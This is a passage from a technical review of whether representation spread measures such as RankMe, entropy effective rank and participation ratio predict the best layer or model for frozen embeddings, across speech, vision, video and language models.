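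Further training after pretraining can raise or lower effective rank. Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rose when it learned to imitate example answers and when it learned from human preferences, but fell during a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, that final stage made the model more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256.

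### Layers of one model

The best HuBERT layer depended on the task. Layer 6 was best for phonemes, layers 3 and 6 for keywords, and layer 3 for identifying speakers, although layers 6 and 9 had a higher RankMe than layer 3. Aldeneh and colleagues computed RankMe on the same recordings for every task, so its ordering of the layers was the same each time and could not have matched the best layer for every task. According to Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues, a second speech study, by Whetten and colleagues (2025), also found that rank correlates with performance but doesn't reliably identify the best layer.

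*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, on 32 tasks from the MTEB benchmark, such as classification, clustering and judging sentence similarity. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2 to 16 percentage points.

Skean and colleagues compared these scores with two entropies, whose exponentials are entropy effective ranks of uncentred embeddings. Prompt entropy measures how widely the tokens of a single text are spread. Dataset entropy uses the average token embedding of each text and measures the spread across texts, so it is closer to the measures used for images. (The paper also states that an effective rank computed from singular values can't exceed the exponential of this entropy. The inequality runs the other way.)

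In Pythia-410M, both entropies were strongly and inversely correlated with task performance, so layers with less spread tended to do better. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers discard noise while keeping useful information. In many language models, the first token's embedding is also enlarged in the middle layers, which could produce the same pattern by lowering both entropies when the embeddings are uncentred. Leaving out the first token and centring the averages would show how much of the relationship remains.

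For BERT, dataset entropy was one of the two measures most strongly related to performance. The relationship was measured with distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and so can't show whether more spread goes with better or worse performance.

Skean and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy kept rising towards the last layers in four of the five vision transformers they tested, instead of peaking at mid-depth. The exception, AIM, predicts the patches of an image one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. Its entropy dipped and its accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. They conclude that this kind of training causes the pattern, though AIM is the only vision model in the comparison trained this way.

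A model's later training also seems to affect which layer works best. Three of the seven video and multimodal models that Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues tested are built to predict tokens in sequence. Of these, Gemma 4, which generates text, did best at layers 13 to 15 of its 42. Qwen3-VL-Embedding and LCO-Embedding, which their developers trained to produce embeddings, did best at or near their last layers.

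Those experiments used frozen features to classify cooking videos (Breakfast) and human actions (UCF101), with linear probes trained on eight examples per class, and to cluster the UCF101 videos. On average, choosing the layer with the highest RankMe came closer to the best layer than always choosing the last one. This advantage looks less general when the 21 comparisons are broken down.

| Layer chosen | Median shortfall | Largest shortfall | Better than last layer | Same | Worse |
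|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 0.81 points | 5.58 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Highest entropy effective rank | 1.47 points | 21.72 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Last layer | 0.90 points | 16.94 | – | – | – |

RankMe and the last layer have almost the same median shortfall. At least half of RankMe's average advantage comes from one comparison, Gemma 4's clustering of UCF101, where the last layer fell almost 17 points short. Entropy effective rank beat the last layer more often than RankMe did, but its errors were much larger.

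Across Gemma 4's layers, both measures correlated negatively with performance on the two UCF101 tasks, yet the layer with the highest RankMe was never more than 5.58 points below the best layer. In the random search on I-JEPA, the correlation was high but the top choice was poor. A developer who needs one layer should therefore check how far the chosen layer falls below the best, as well as the correlation.

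Sometimes a model's own output is a better embedding than any of its layers, and choosing a layer by its spread would then miss it. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues tested each layer's vectors, averaged over a video, and each model's output, which may include further processing. On UCF101, X-CLIP's output reached 91.5%, compared with 83.6% for its best layer. On Breakfast, Qwen3-VL-Embedding's output reached 60.3%, compared with 46.5% for its best layer.

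### Different language models

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models to separate the effect of training settings from that of spread. The models had between 4 and 75 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. Most of the study concerns the output weight matrix, which has one row for each of 50,304 tokens and turns the last-layer embedding into a score for each possible next token. Its effective rank depends only on the model's weights, not on any input. An appendix repeats the analysis on last-layer embeddings.

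Training settings strongly affected the effective rank of the output matrix. Larger batches raised it, but the loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, also raised effective rank, although the smallest models performed best with weak weight decay. Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised both effective rank and loss. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Models trained on more text had a higher effective rank and a lower loss, but they also used larger batches, which could account for the higher effective rank.

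Earlier studies attributed the decline of small Pythia models late in training to low effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues confirmed that the loss of Pythia-14M rose as the effective rank of its output matrix dropped. But a similar model they trained with small batches reached a low effective rank without any rise in loss, so low effective rank can't be enough on its own to cause the decline.

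The next table gives Spearman correlations of loss with the effective rank of the output matrix and of the last-layer embeddings. A negative value means models with more spread tended to have lower loss. The adjusted columns use the loss that remains after a linear correction for model size and amount of training text.

| Loss on | Output matrix | Output matrix, adjusted | Embeddings | Embeddings, adjusted |
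|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| Program code | −0.67 | −0.04 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Python, after fine-tuning on it | −0.63 | 0.04 | 0.91 | −0.14 |
| Mathematics, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.11 |

For embeddings, more spread went with a higher loss, the reverse of the result for the output matrix. Model size probably explains most of this. The embeddings had between 64 and 768 dimensions, and the study appears to report effective rank as a share of that number. If this share falls as models get wider, small models will have a higher share and a higher loss. The correlation almost disappears after the adjustment.

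A different adjustment, based on a standard formula for how loss falls with size and data, left the first embedding correlation at 0.73. The formula may have fitted these models poorly, since a linear correction for the same two quantities removes the correlation. Controlling for the training settings as well gave a correlation of −0.12. Adding the embeddings' effective rank to a prediction based on size, computing and data explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance in loss on ordinary text. It explained an additional seven points for fine-tuning on Python and three for mathematics. Effective rank may therefore help predict how well a model will fine-tune, which is different from how well its frozen features work.

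Models can also have the same loss but different spectra. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu and colleagues compared language models at the same loss and found that their activation spectra differed clearly between batch sizes but much less between random seeds. Kulkarni and colleagues, however, found that the effective rank of their last-layer embeddings hardly changed with batch size. The optimiser may explain part of the disagreement, because most of the *Spectral Lens* models were trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that made the spectrum more sensitive to batch size than the commonly used Adam did. The studies also used different measures, and the slope of the spectrum's tail can change without much change in effective rank.

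Neither study compares trained language models by the accuracy of a classifier on their frozen embeddings, as Arputharaj and colleagues did for 260 vision networks. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) come closer with a small experiment in *Style or Content?*. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to tell which of two English Bible translations a passage came from, and varied the overlap, the share of training passages that appeared in both translations. A classifier can recognise the translation by what a passage is about when there is no overlap, but has to rely on style when the overlap is full.

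They then froze each classifier and took its 256-dimensional embedding from just before the final classification. To test whether this embedding still identified the passage, they trained one linear map for each translation to place two versions of the same passage close together. They then checked whether a passage's nearest neighbour in the other translation was the same passage. Accuracy fell steadily from above 70% for the classifier trained with no overlap to below 10% for the one trained with full overlap.

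| Overlap in training | Entropy effective rank | Participation ratio | Style accuracy on fully shared passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.240 | 1.055 | 55.3% |
| 20% | 1.247 | 1.059 | 65.4% |
| 40% | 1.320 | 1.078 | 75.5% |
| 60% | 1.442 | 1.110 | 81.8% |
| 80% | 1.485 | 1.120 | 86.7% |
| 100% | 1.489 | 1.133 | 86.7% |

By either measure, all six classifiers look almost completely collapsed. In each, one direction has over 94% of the variance, much as neural collapse would predict for two classes. The linear maps still identified most passages from the embeddings with the lowest spread. They could scale up the low-variance directions that held this information, but those directions have little effect on effective rank or participation ratio.

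The small differences in spread are no more useful for predicting accuracy. As overlap increased, both measures rose, style accuracy on shared passages rose or stayed level, and passage retrieval got worse. Spread therefore has an almost perfect positive rank correlation with style accuracy and a perfect negative one with retrieval accuracy. These correlations come from six settings of one fine-tuned model, so they are little evidence about language models in general, but they show that the sign can depend entirely on which labels the features are used to predict.
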